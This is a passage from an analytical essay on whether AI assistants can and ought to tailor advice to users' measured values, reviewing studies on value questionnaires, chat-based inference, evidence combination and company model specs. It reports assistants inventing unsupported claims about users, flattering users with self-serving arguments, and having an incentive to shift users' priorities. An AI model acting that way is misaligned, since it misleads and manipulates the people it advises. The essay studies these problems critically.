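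GPT-4o had 200 answers from each person and still did slightly worse than a method that predicted the most common answer worldwide for everybody. The answers did contain useful information, since a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up similar respondents, beat the worldwide majority answer by almost nine points. GPT-4o used this information poorly, and a much smaller model did better after training. When Jiang and colleagues kept finer distinctions between answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 35.6%, compared with 48.7% for the majority answer and 59.5% for the nearest-neighbour method.

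The 200 answers helped much more on some subjects than on others. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy on religious values from 37.2% to 72.8%, but accuracy on economic values stayed at 58%. If a respondent says that God is very important in her life, her other religious answers become much easier to predict. Her 200 answers may include nothing as closely related to a question about income inequality, or to Maya's question about leaving her father.

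These results are for 2024 models. Later studies used different tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable. In *ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025), models turned up to 232 facts and answers about a person into a life story before predicting that person's other answers to the World Values Survey. This improved accuracy by more than 10% over retrieving only the relevant answers, so accuracy can depend on how a profile is presented to the model.

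*ExpertIVS* (2026) comes closer to an assistant's task because it withholds all of a person's answers about one area of their values. Gemini 2.5 Flash received demographic information and a profile covering 12 value dimensions, then predicted the person's answers on a thirteenth. It was right 57.4% of the time, 5.3% better than the baseline. Accuracy tended to be lowest on the dimensions with the most uncertain answers, where knowing the individual ought to matter most.

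Other researchers build "digital twins", models that answer as a particular person would, based on that person's interviews or survey answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises several such projects. One tested twins on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, and scored them relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. Twins built from interviews and survey data scored 0.86, compared with 0.74 for those built from demographic information alone.

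The advantage can disappear when the questions are unlike the data used to build the twin. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins built with detailed personal data scored 0.748 on new outcomes, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographic information and 0.629 for random answers. The personal data improved the correlation between the twins' answers and people's real ones, though it remained modest.

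Two more recent studies are also discouraging. The four models in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) did no better than a simple demographic lookup on the General Social Survey, and did 14 to 22 percentage points worse than the lookup on the World Values Survey. In one test in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models received a person's actual scores on the Big Five personality traits, much as an assistant would receive a value profile. Across the study's tests, many models still gave answers close to their predictions for people in general. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only a partial one.

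Models more capable than GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash now exist, and they may use the same information better. The nearest-neighbour result suggests that improvement is possible. But better reasoning about a profile can't supply facts that the profile lacks, such as how Maya weighs her father's illness against this job.

### Evidence that people want different answers

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the other side in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Before collecting Community Alignment, a separate dataset of choices between responses, they surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each respondent saw 20 everyday requests, such as for productivity tips or help talking to one's mother, and chose among four responses to each.

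In most of the sets, the responses differed along one of two dimensions that researchers had found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Each of these sets contained a response from each end of the dimension, a balanced response, and an ordinary response from Llama-3.3-70B. Zhang and colleagues scored the responses from the two ends as 0 and 1 and the balanced response as 0.5, then averaged the scores of each participant's choices.

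Participants in every country varied widely around a balanced average, and a substantial share leaned towards each combination of values. By contrast, almost all of the 21 language models that answered the same requests in English leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a combination that matched only 41% of the participants. On this evidence, a single style of answer doesn't suit everyone, and survey dimensions describe some of what people disagree about.

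However, some of the spread must be due to chance. About 14 of a participant's 20 requests concerned these two dimensions, or seven each if evenly divided. The main analysis left out every choice of the ordinary Llama response, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. That leaves about three choices per dimension for a typical American. Someone who picked at random among the other three responses would typically land about 0.24 from the middle of the scale, so a wide spread would appear even if nobody had consistent preferences.

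A smaller pilot study also supports the dimensions. About 200 people in each country evaluated responses and wrote some of their own, and the same two dimensions were prominent among the values on which their preferences differed. The Community Alignment dataset could also help separate preference from chance, because it has a median of 67 comparisons per person. If each person's choices in half of their comparisons predicted their choices in the other half, the differences between people would reflect more than chance.

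Even then, it would be unclear whether a questionnaire could identify who wants which answer. Zhang and colleagues inferred people's values from the responses they chose. They found that the two dimensions did not explain why these choices differed between countries, although the same dimensions explain large differences between countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the requests were everyday and non-political, and they warn against assuming that survey results carry over to chatbots.

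### How both results could be true

The study also helps explain why values were such an uncommon reason in PRISM. PRISM's responses came from 21 models with similar leanings, so users often had little choice between different values. Zhang and colleagues retrained models on PRISM's requests, replacing the users with an AI judge that always chose the response closest to a given value. With PRISM's original responses, the retrained models hardly moved towards that value. When a single model had written four deliberately varied responses to each request, the retrained models usually beat the models they started from about 70 to 90% of the time. Since choosing only by value among the original responses had so little effect, real users' choices among them can't reveal much about a profile.

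The studies also make different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared people on one dimension at a time, such as how traditional they like their answers to be, while Yao and colleagues compared several values within one person for one question. A profile could be reasonably good at predicting how people differ on one dimension but bad at predicting how one person's values compare on a given question.

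Suppose a user ranks conformity above self-direction on the questionnaire and asks about a personal life choice. The average shares for that topic were 0.36 for self-direction and 0.12 for conformity. If she gives conformity twice the usual share, all of it at the expense of self-direction, the shares become about 0.25 for self-direction and 0.23 for conformity, so self-direction still comes first. An assistant that followed the order in her profile would wrongly put conformity first, although the profile correctly shows that conformity matters far more to her than to most people. An assistant that started from the usual priorities for the topic and adjusted them using her profile could get the order right.

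Yao and colleagues did not adjust for topic when they compared the profiles with the rankings, so their 53% figure may underestimate what a profile can contribute. Their data include each person's profile, the topic and the situated ranking, which would be enough to test this.

A better test for an assistant would use people's own decisions. Participants would complete the PVQ-RR some weeks beforehand, then bring a real problem and choose between answers that are equally accurate and well written but prioritize different values. Researchers could compare four ways of predicting each choice: the usual priorities for the topic, those priorities adjusted by an average person's profile, those priorities adjusted by the participant's own profile, and the participant's answer to one question about what matters most to them in this case. If the participant's own profile improved the predictions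 by several points, it would be useful when users ask for advice without explaining themselves. If it added nothing once the participant had answered the question, an assistant would do better to ask Maya about her father and the job than to consult her scores.

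## Building a user model from a questionnaire and other evidence

An assistant that has worked with Maya for a year can draw on her questionnaire, the answers she has rated, a long record of conversations, whatever she says about the job today, and any corrections she has made to what it stores about her. A developer can use all of these to build a per-user value model, meaning any stored representation of her values that shapes the assistant's answers. Combining these sources makes sense because they tend to be wrong in different ways.

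| Source | What it captures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Value questionnaire | General priorities, including ones she has never mentioned | Random error and self-flattery; little about any one decision |
| Past ratings of answers | What she liked in practice | Most ratings reflect helpfulness or accuracy, on familiar kinds of request |
| Conversation | The people, plans and worries in her life | Subjects she never raises can look unimportant |
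| Priorities stated for this case | The order that matters for this decision | She has to answer a question, may not know, and may decide differently next time |
| A profile she can edit | Her own corrections | Errors survive if she never looks, and a plausible error may convince her |

### What past ratings reveal

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, turned people's ratings into short written descriptions of their values. One language model read some of a person's ratings, such as which chatbot conversations she had called toxic, and wrote the description. A second model, trained on other people's ratings, used the description to predict how she had rated the remaining items. A typical entry in these free-text profiles was "High tolerance for offensive language". The profiles are not questionnaire scores, and nobody took the PVQ.

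To compare the profiles with other information about a person, Sorensen and colleagues measured usable information, which is how much a description improves a model's predictions. The model gives each possible answer a probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's real answer. Then

usable information = average loss without the description − average loss with it

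Suppose the model gives each of a person's real answers a probability of 50% without a description of her and 60% with one. In base-2 logarithms, the loss falls from 1 to 0.74, so the description contains 0.26 bits of usable information per answer. This measure depends on the model because it counts only information that the model can use.

The person's own past ratings, given to the model as examples, contained the most usable information. The best free-text profiles kept over 70% of that information on the four large datasets. Demographic information usually added little, except on OpinionQA, a set of US opinion polls, where it beat the profiles because it included political affiliation.

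The 70% figure overstates how useful the profiles would be to an assistant. In one of the four datasets, Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty in a collection of moral judgements as a separate rater, so the "raters" weren't people. The other three concern political opinions, hate speech and toxicity. For the opinion and toxicity data, sorting people into two groups and giving each group one shared description kept more than half of the usable information, so much of the benefit came from knowing which group a person belonged to.

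Sorensen and colleagues also predicted ratings only from other ratings of the same kind. A profile based on Maya's toxicity ratings might predict her next toxicity rating very well and reveal nothing about how she weighs her father against her career. They did not test whether such a profile carries over to new kinds of request, and this ability to carry over is the main attraction of a questionnaire. Their data on chatbot preferences, which come closest to an assistant's work, were too few for a firm comparison and came from PRISM, whose users rarely gave their values as a reason for preferring an answer.

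### What conversation reveals

Conversation covers more of a person's life. In the month-long study by Yun and colleagues, the 20 participants sent the chatbot about 159 messages each, on subjects from rodeos to burnout. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each person's chats and answered all 57 PVQ-RR items as if it were that person. The value scores from its answers correlated with people's own at about 0.58. Its ratings matched theirs exactly on 30.1% of items and came within one point on 63.6%. Random answers would give about 17% and 44%.

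Even the improvement over random ticking is partly misleading, because a model can get close to most people's ratings by predicting typical ratings. For freedom of thought, 74.6% of the model's ratings were within one point, but the weighted kappa was 0.01, barely above chance, so the ratings hardly distinguished people who valued it more from those who valued it less. Agreement was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41), and it was 0.33 for caring for close people, Maya's top value.

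Participants also saw the two profiles as unlabelled charts, one from their survey answers and one from their chats. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) chose the survey chart as the better picture of their values. But they had rated chat-based answers as slightly more like them than survey-based ones (77% against 73%). These results are compatible because the ratings covered both the opinion in an answer and its style, and only the chats showed how a person talks. One participant recognised her "exact words". The gap is also small for 20 people, and on the question about wealth the survey-based answers scored 77% and the chat-based ones 76%.

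Of the five people who preferred the chart based on their chats, one found that she had misread several survey questions. Another said that, as a Korean, she tended to pick the middle of the scale, and that the model's bolder ratings suited her better. Chats can therefore correct some of the errors in questionnaire answers.

### Reading silence as indifference

They also introduce an error of their own. One participant rated his country's security and stability 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2 and wrote, in his voice, that it was "not really something I think about", but the subject had never come up. The prompt required a score from 1 to 6 on every item, so the model turned missing evidence into a low score.

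Silence is evidence of indifference only if people who care about something would have been more likely to mention it. Suppose half of all users care a lot about national security. If 90% of them never mention it to a chatbot, and neither do 95% of the others, then silence lowers the chance that a user cares from 50% to

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.95) = 49%

Maya's silence about her father would be stronger evidence if she spent an hour discussing a move four hours away and never mentioned him. If only 20% of people who care about a frail parent would leave that parent out of such a conversation, compared with 80% of those who don't, the probability that she cares would fall from 50% to 20%.

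The simplest remedy is to let the model answer "no data". Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, did this when they inferred values from people's messages to friends, relatives and colleagues. In their pilot tests, models without that option gave artificially low ratings to values that nobody had discussed. The model also rated how revealing each conversation was and how clearly each value showed in it, both from 0 to 100. Each rating of a value then counted towards the profile with the weight

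weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight ÷ 100) × confidence ÷ 100

A chat about what time to meet therefore counts for little, and a value mentioned in passing counts for less than one discussed at length.

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also leaves a value unmeasured when a passage has no bearing on it. Its system splits a text into short statements about the writer, such as wanting to do well in an exam. A statement's score on each relevant value is the probability that it supports the value minus the probability that it opposes it. The system then averages these scores to get the writer's overall score for that value. In 791 blogs, 86.6% of the individual scores were consistent with the writer's overall score. This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because the overall score is an average of those same individual scores.

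Ye and colleagues compared their scores with those from an older method, which counts words that a dictionary links to each value. For the four broad values, the two methods' scores for the same value correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. They take the fact that the correlations were mostly positive as support for their method, and they attribute crude errors to the dictionary method, such as counting the word "money" as evidence of valuing power when the writer had handed found money to the police. They may be right about the dictionary, but if so, agreement with it can't show that the new method works. They did not compare either method with the bloggers' own accounts of their values.

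### One relationship at a time

A conversation also shows how somebody behaves with a particular listener. Koo and colleagues collected 79 chat logs from 18 people and built a separate profile for each relationship. A simple classifier using only the values expressed in a new conversation matched it to the right relationship 36.8% of the time, against 23.0% by chance. One participant scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in the log from a student project he led than in the log from one where he was an ordinary member. Another participant scored high on achievement in a group that tried to finish video games as fast as possible.

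Before seeing any results, participants also said in which of two relationships they showed more of a given value. Excluding neutral answers, their choices matched the system's 71.2% of the time. The questions covered only the largest differences the system had found for each person, so the system would probably do worse on smaller ones.

An assistant is one more listener, and people often consult it mainly about work. If Maya uses hers for spreadsheets and difficult emails to her manager, she will come across as ambitious and rather guarded. One of Koo and colleagues' participants pointed out that he called people or met them in person for important conversations. Koo and colleagues warn against assuming that the values people express misrepresent the ones they hold. Maya's emails may accurately record how she behaves at work and still be a poor guide to what she wants for her family.

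### Letting users correct the profile

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that major chatbots already let users read and delete what the system has stored about them. It also cites earlier studies in which people were often surprised by what companies had inferred about them in advertising profiles. A written profile is easier to correct than a string of numbers, if editing it has the effect the user expects. Sorensen and colleagues gave Gemini two of their free-text profiles and two sets of predictions, and asked it to match them. On the large datasets it was right 92 to 96% of the time, so the profiles changed the predictions in ways that made sense from their wording. But they had chosen pairs with very different predictions, so the effect of a small edit might be less obvious.

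Users may have a lot to correct. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and had them write things like a dating profile or a gift suggestion. Depending on the model, 35 to 49% of the claims about the person had no support in the three facts. Some tasks practically required invention, such as describing the person's flat, where the rate reached 59%, but it was still 27% in the most concrete tasks. In a small follow-up with two of the invented people, most models kept adding guesses to their stored profiles, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5% of them. Sun and colleagues had told the models to preserve earlier entries, so this result shows what can happen under a careless design more than what usually happens.

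Users may also accept an error because it sounds plausible. The man who had rated his country's security 5 read the model's reasoning and said, "Wait, this one is really true." He may have learned something about himself, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded him to give up a value he holds. An assistant can reduce this risk by asking for the user's view before it shows its own, and by linking each entry to the conversation behind it. Koo and colleagues' participants used such links to check their scores. One rejected a low universalism score because the model had taken a joke with his mother literally. Another was surprised by her high self-direction score with her boss until she reread the messages and saw how much freedom he gave her.

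### Combining two uncertain scores

Suppose that Tom, who rates caring for his family highly but rarely visits his mother, scores 0.8 points above the average person on caring. High scores are more likely than average ones to contain a lucky error, so the best estimate of his true position is less than 0.8. The standard correction, shrinkage, pulls the score towards the average in proportion to its unreliability:

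estimate = average + (score − average) × true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

The earlier standard-error example had an SD of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.7, so the true variance is about 0.45 and the error variance about 0.19. The fraction is then 0.45 ÷ 0.64, or 0.70, and Tom's +0.8 shrinks to about +0.56.

Each score should shrink towards the average for that value, not towards zero. The typical centred score for caring in Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups was +0.79. Shrinking Maya's +1.33 towards that average gives +1.17, while shrinking it towards zero would wrongly give +0.93. A developer could use the average for Maya's country or age group instead, but that would bring back some of the demographic guesswork that questionnaires are meant to avoid.

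Suppose Tom's chats also contain evidence. He once asked for help choosing a present for his mother and twice for help wording an excuse. Together, the chats give an estimate of +0.1 for him, with an error variance of 0.30. To combine the evidence, the assistant weights each piece by one divided by its error variance.

| Evidence about Tom | Position relative to the average | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
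| What people in general are like | 0 | 0.45 | 2.22 |
| Questionnaire | +0.8 | 0.19 | 5.26 |
| Chats | +0.1 | 0.30 | 3.33 |

estimate = (5.26 × 0.8 + 3.33 × 0.1) ÷ (2.22 + 5.26 + 3.33) = +0.42

The chats lower the estimate from +0.56 to about +0.42 and its standard error from 0.37 to 0.30. If Tom had never mentioned his mother, the chats should add no evidence and the estimate should stay at +0.56. Scoring that silence as −1.0 with the same error variance would lower the estimate to +0.08, wrongly implying that Tom, who puts his family first, cares about them no more than most people do.

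The error variance of 0.30 for chats is invented and may be too low. With these figures, questionnaire and chat scores would correlate at 0.65 across users, while Yun and colleagues found about 0.58. If the two correlations are comparable, the error variance should be closer to 0.49, and Tom's estimate would be +0.46. A developer could calculate the error variance for each value from users who have provided both questionnaire answers and chats, and would probably find large differences between values.

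### When the errors are not independent

The calculation assumes that the errors in the two sources are independent, meaning that if the questionnaire overstates Tom's caring, the chats are no more or less likely to overstate it too. This assumption can fail because of how Tom presents himself. If he likes to appear a devoted son, he may tick 6 on the questionnaire and also tell the assistant how much he misses his mother.

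Suppose both sources give Tom a score of +0.8. If their errors are independent, the combined estimate is +0.64, with a standard error of 0.30. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the standard error is 0.35 and the estimate is only +0.58, hardly more than the +0.56 from the questionnaire alone. Agreement between two things Tom has said about himself is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Evidence he has less control over, such as whether he keeps a reminder to visit switched on for months, would be more useful, though it has its own problems.

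Errors can also repeat within one source. Suppose the chats' error variance is 0.30, with 0.20 from Tom's habit of discussing only work with the assistant and 0.10 from random misreadings. Ten times as many work chats would reduce the random part to 0.01 but leave the 0.20 unchanged, for a total of 0.21. If the average reading stayed at +0.1, the estimate would be +0.38. An assistant that counted every chat as independent evidence would calculate a variance of 0.03 and an estimate of +0.18. With enough chats about work, it would give the questionnaire almost no weight.

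### What to store, and for how long

Each entry in a value model should have an estimate, a standard error, a date and a source, or be marked "no data" if there is no evidence. The assistant needs the standard error to combine sources and recognise close calls, and it needs the source to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

The standard errors should come from comparisons with real users, not from the model's own confidence ratings. Sun and colleagues had each model check its own claims about a person. Within a given model, these checks were moderately good at separating unsupported claims from supported ones. But across the 12 models, those that flagged the fewest of their own claims as unsupported tended to make the most unsupported claims (a correlation of −0.60, with a wide margin of error). A developer who chose the model that flagged the fewest claims might well end up with one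 that makes more unsupported claims than most.

A user's scores should shrink toward zero as they get older, but slowly. In the Dutch panel, people's lasting priorities appeared to correlate at roughly 0.80 over 12 years. After 12 years, Tom's score of +0.56 should therefore shrink to 0.80 × 0.56, or +0.45, and its standard error should grow from 0.37 to 0.50. After three years, the score should still be about +0.53. Young users' scores should shrink faster. Koo and colleagues gave recent conversations more weight in their pilots and saw no meaningful improvement.

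### When to ask

An assistant should ask about a value when its advice depends on that value and the estimate is too uncertain to settle the matter. Suppose Tom's estimate for caring, expressed as a centred score, is +1.21 with a standard error of 0.30, and his estimate for achievement is +0.90 with a standard error of 0.37. The gap is 0.31 and its standard error is

√(0.30² + 0.37²) = 0.48

so there is about a 26% chance that achievement really comes first. If Tom asks whether to take on regular Saturday shifts, the advice may depend on that order, and one question is well worth his time. If he asks for the cheapest train to his mother's town, the same uncertainty doesn't matter.

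Questions can also annoy users. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that are unsure what a user prefers, treats two opposite habits as errors. Over-probing means asking for something the user has already said. Epistemic overreach means basing an answer on a guess about the user without saying so. An assistant with no good moment to ask can still avoid overreach by stating its assumption, for example "I'm assuming you'd want to be within an hour of your father".

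### When the current request should win

Maya's answer about this job should override her profile rather than be averaged with it. A high general score for freedom of action is no evidence that she is wrong when she says paying for her father's care comes first in this decision.

Several recent benchmarks test whether assistants account for this difference, though for preferences rather than values. *PairPref* (2026) holds a stored preference and a request fixed and changes only the situation, to test whether a model detects that the preference no longer fits. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) covers preferences about how an assistant behaves. These vary by context and change over time, so the assistant has to apply each one only where it belongs and revise it when it changes.

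For the same reason, the assistant shouldn't add Maya's answer directly to her general profile. Putting security first while her father needs care doesn't mean she wants a cautious holiday. The assistant can store the answer with this decision and change her general scores only if she keeps putting security first in unrelated decisions.

### When values should stay out of the answer

Many requests don't involve the user's values, and then the assistant should ignore the profile. Current models may be worse at ignoring a profile than at using one. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help her sleep. An assistant that applies the stored preference may suggest fast tracks.

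Feng and colleagues paired everyday requests with stored preferences and asked models whether to ignore the preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate. When the right choice was to ignore it, people were correct 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 was correct 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%, although the prompt included an instruction to consider whether the preference applied. It isn't clear that more capable models do worse, as Feng and colleagues conclude, because the smallest model did worst. Newer models may do better. With several stored preferences at once, no model judged all of them correctly in more than 12% of cases, which matters here because a value profile contains 19 scores.

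Deciding which of the user's preferences and values apply before writing the answer should help. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) frames the task this way, labeling each stored preference "apply" or "suppress". Poole and Jahanbakhsh's classifier does something similar for values, but it triggers personalization if just one value is partly relevant, even when the user's score for that value is close to average. A stricter version would require that the value be clearly linked to the request and that the user's score differ from the average by more than its likely error.

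Feng and colleagues' own remedy is to estimate how likely the user would have been to word her request this way if she had wanted the preference applied. Somebody who wanted drums at bedtime would probably have said so, which makes it more likely that "something to help me sleep" means quiet music. The method raised the accuracy of the models' judgements by about 35% and fixed around 80% of a set of bad answers from a large commercial assistant.

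## Whether matching a person's measured values is the right aim

Suppose researchers had solved every problem discussed so far, so that the questionnaire gave exact scores that meant the same thing everywhere, stayed up to date and applied to the decision a user asks about. Viktor, another invented user, ranks power above benevolence. He leads a small team, and a colleague has gone on long sick leave in the middle of a prominent project. If he asks to take over the project permanently, he will probably get the promotion she was working towards. He asks the assistant whether he should.

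An assistant that follows his profile would need an argument like this:

1. Viktor cares more about power than about benevolence.
2. Taking over the project serves power, and leaving it to his colleague serves benevolence.
3. An assistant ought to recommend the option that serves what its user cares about more.
4. So the assistant ought to recommend taking over the project.

The first two statements are about Viktor and his situation. A psychologist can check his ranking, and Viktor can object that his colleague would be glad to be rid of the project. The claim about what an assistant ought to do is a moral one, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that facts about what people do or believe never settle what we ought to do, because people can be mistaken.

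This gap is easy to miss because "values" has two senses. Schwartz uses the word for goals that a person considers important, whatever their merits. Gabriel uses it, roughly, for facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. A developer who matches a Schwartz profile and calls the result "value alignment" has confused the psychological sense with the moral one.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) doesn't ask whether people approve of their own priorities. A respondent can truthfully tick "very much like me" beside a description of a man who wants others to do what he says, and still wish to be less like him.

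An assistant that treats everybody alike has the same weakness as one that relies on questionnaires. It depends on the moral premise that it ought to put first whatever its developer or its raters preferred, and that premise also needs a defence.

### Serving the user's own priorities

The usual reason for following a user's priorities is autonomy. Viktor has to live his life, and a software company has no obvious authority to decide that he should be less ambitious. Giving everyone the same advice isn't neutral, since the default advice in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's tests was a worse fit for people who prized power than for most others.

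But autonomy is a weaker reason to match Viktor's measured values than it seems. It gives the assistant a reason to respect the decisions he makes, but he is asking because he hasn't made one. If the assistant works out an answer from his scores and argues for it, he plays a smaller part in the decision than if it had only told him what was at stake.

One of the problems Gabriel raises for AI that serves the preferences people reveal in their behaviour also applies to value scores. People adapt their preferences to what they can get. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone with few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to going without. A woman whose family has always made her decisions might rate freedom of action low partly because she has never had any. Her low score would be accurate, but an assistant that matched it would help to keep her from making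 her own decisions.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the general idea that an AI system should satisfy one person's preferences as fully as possible. They accept it for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. In harder cases, they argue, a person's values may be incommensurable, so that no common scale measures them. Suppose Maya can't choose between the job and her father. If she valued the two options exactly equally, an extra £500 a year would make her choose the job. It probably wouldn't, so the options aren't equal, although neither is better.

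Poole and Jahanbakhsh's formula has no way to represent that situation, because any two values come out either ordered or tied.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant with a broad role to align with the values behind people's preferences, which still gives defenders of value profiles some support. But by values they mean the reasons and concepts from which a person constructs a preference, and a profile of nineteen numbers contains very little of that. An assistant could learn from Maya's scores that caring matters to her, but not what she thinks a good daughter owes her father.

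### Serving what the user would endorse on reflection

Another proposal is to serve the preferences a user would have if she were rational and well informed. This would correct for simple mistakes. For example, Viktor may not know that his colleague is coming back next month, and Maya may not know what a nurse costs.

Relying on the preferences a person would have with full information and good reasoning about means does not rule out goals that are bad in themselves. Gabriel, following David Hume, points out that these are compatible with any end. Viktor might want the project just as much if he were perfectly informed.

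Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add the problem that what people want can change. Some changes come from learning, which makes the later preference better informed. Others come from drift, or from choice, as when somebody practises an art in order to appreciate it more. If Maya takes the job and after two years cares more about her career than she does now, neither version of her is better informed about what matters. An assistant that serves only whatever priorities she has at the time also has an incentive to change them, because doing so could help it succeed. Even a short chat can shift people's reported values for a few minutes.

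*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes asking people directly which values they endorse. Its process, Moral Graph Elicitation, collects values from a group of users and builds a "moral graph". Each entry consists of a context and two values, the second of which people judged wiser than the first in that context. This improves on the PVQ, which doesn't ask about particular contexts or which values are wiser. But the judgments are the group's. Maya might learn that many people in her position thought it wiser to be open with a parent than to spare him worry. That is a useful suggestion, but it doesn't show that she would agree.

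OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI warns against following instructions only literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Its example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model may point this out and help her think, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

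A value profile makes that last mistake tempting because it looks like a record of the user's decisions. Under OpenAI's standard, the assistant could remind Maya that she put caring for the people close to her first and ask how the job fits with that, but it could not skip the question and tell her to stay.

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic applies a similar test to reliance on its model, accepting the kinds that a person would endorse on reflection. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue.

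### Keeping limits that apply to everyone

Viktor's colleague hasn't filled in a questionnaire, and the advice affects her at least as much as him. One way to combine a user's direction with fixed constraints, which Gabriel considers, is John Stuart Mill's harm principle that people may do as they wish unless it harms somebody else. Since people disagree about morality, Gabriel thinks the task is to find fair principles that they can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the one true moral theory and build it into AI.

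*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposes a three-tier policy framework for limiting personalisation. National or international rules set the outer bounds, the organisation that provides the model can narrow them, and users personalise within what remains. OpenAI's rules have a broadly similar structure. Its *Model Spec* (2025) set out red-line principles on human safety and human rights, and according to Mowshowitz the 2026 revision left them unchanged.

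These outer limits rarely determine what advice to give. No sensible law forbids Viktor from asking for the project or Maya from moving away. The harm principle doesn't settle Viktor's case either. His colleague would lose something she wanted, but so does everyone who loses a fair competition.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' alternative is more useful in ordinary cases. They want AI systems to follow norms suited to their social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. A good human adviser who knew that Viktor was ambitious would help him get promoted. She would also tell him plainly how the move would affect his colleague, and she wouldn't help him hint to his manager that people on sick leave are unreliable. On this view, Viktor's profile can affect what the answer emphasizes, but the answer would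 cover the effect on his colleague whatever his benevolence score.

But people also disagree about what makes a good adviser. A career coach, a priest and a trade union official would each give Viktor different advice and think they had done the job properly. Somebody has to choose between these models of the role, and Viktor's colleague probably won't take part in that choice.

### Showing several perspectives

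An assistant can also make the best case for each option, say which values each case appeals to, and leave the choice to the user. This doesn't require an exact profile, so a wrong score does less damage. It also suits people whose values are incommensurable, since the assistant doesn't claim that one value outweighs another. Some users want this. In Yao and colleagues' analysis of PRISM, users gave "several viewpoints" as a reason for preferring a response about as often as they gave agreement with their own values.

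Presenting the values on each side of a dilemma is not fully neutral, because a single dilemma can involve half a dozen of the 19 values, and the assistant still has to choose which to present and in what order. A thoroughly balanced answer can also make a poor option look respectable. Maya has only a week, and she may have already heard both sides from her friends.

If Maya wants a recommendation, the assistant can give a conditional one: she should turn the job down if being near her father matters most to her in this decision, and take it if earning enough to pay for his care matters more. This makes the moral premise explicit and lets Maya supply it herself. Her profile can still suggest which conditions to mention, but I would also include the strongest consideration on the other side, so that what she thinks about isn't determined by her profile.

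### What OpenAI's rules imply for a value profile

OpenAI bases the revised Model Spec on five principles, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Within OpenAI's limits, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of those values.

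This effectively ranks the evidence, and a questionnaire does not come first. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the new rules on memory and context in more detail. Preferences that a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority. The model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't use information merely because it has it. It also shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference.

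*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports another rule that applies directly to value-matched advice. Users can ask a model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear. A profile inferred from chats would therefore not permit an assistant to take the user's side. A completed questionnaire is a harder case. Filling it in comes close to a request if the developer told Maya that her answers would tilt the advice, but it is not a request if she took it out of curiosity.

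Poole and Jahanbakhsh's prompts, which forbid the model to name the values it is targeting, also fit badly with these rules. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI wants its models to give complete and correct answers to questions about how they used context. A model could leave the values out of its first reply and still disclose them when asked, but few users would know to ask.

All this describes OpenAI's aims. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

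### Flattery and entrenchment

An assistant with information about a user's values can also predict what she would like to hear. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, after seeing the advisers' answers, people most often chose the one that used their own reasons to argue for the option their values seemed to count against. Of the 121 participants, 107 (88%) put concern for others above achievement and power. So in dilemmas that set these against each other, this adviser usually recommended the self-interested option and defended it as good for other people.

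Some participants may simply have enjoyed learning that the profitable choice was also the kind one. The experiment can't show whether they did, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that matching a person's values prevents flattery. For example, advising Maya to take the job for her father's sake appeals to her top value, but it may also give her the excuse she wanted.

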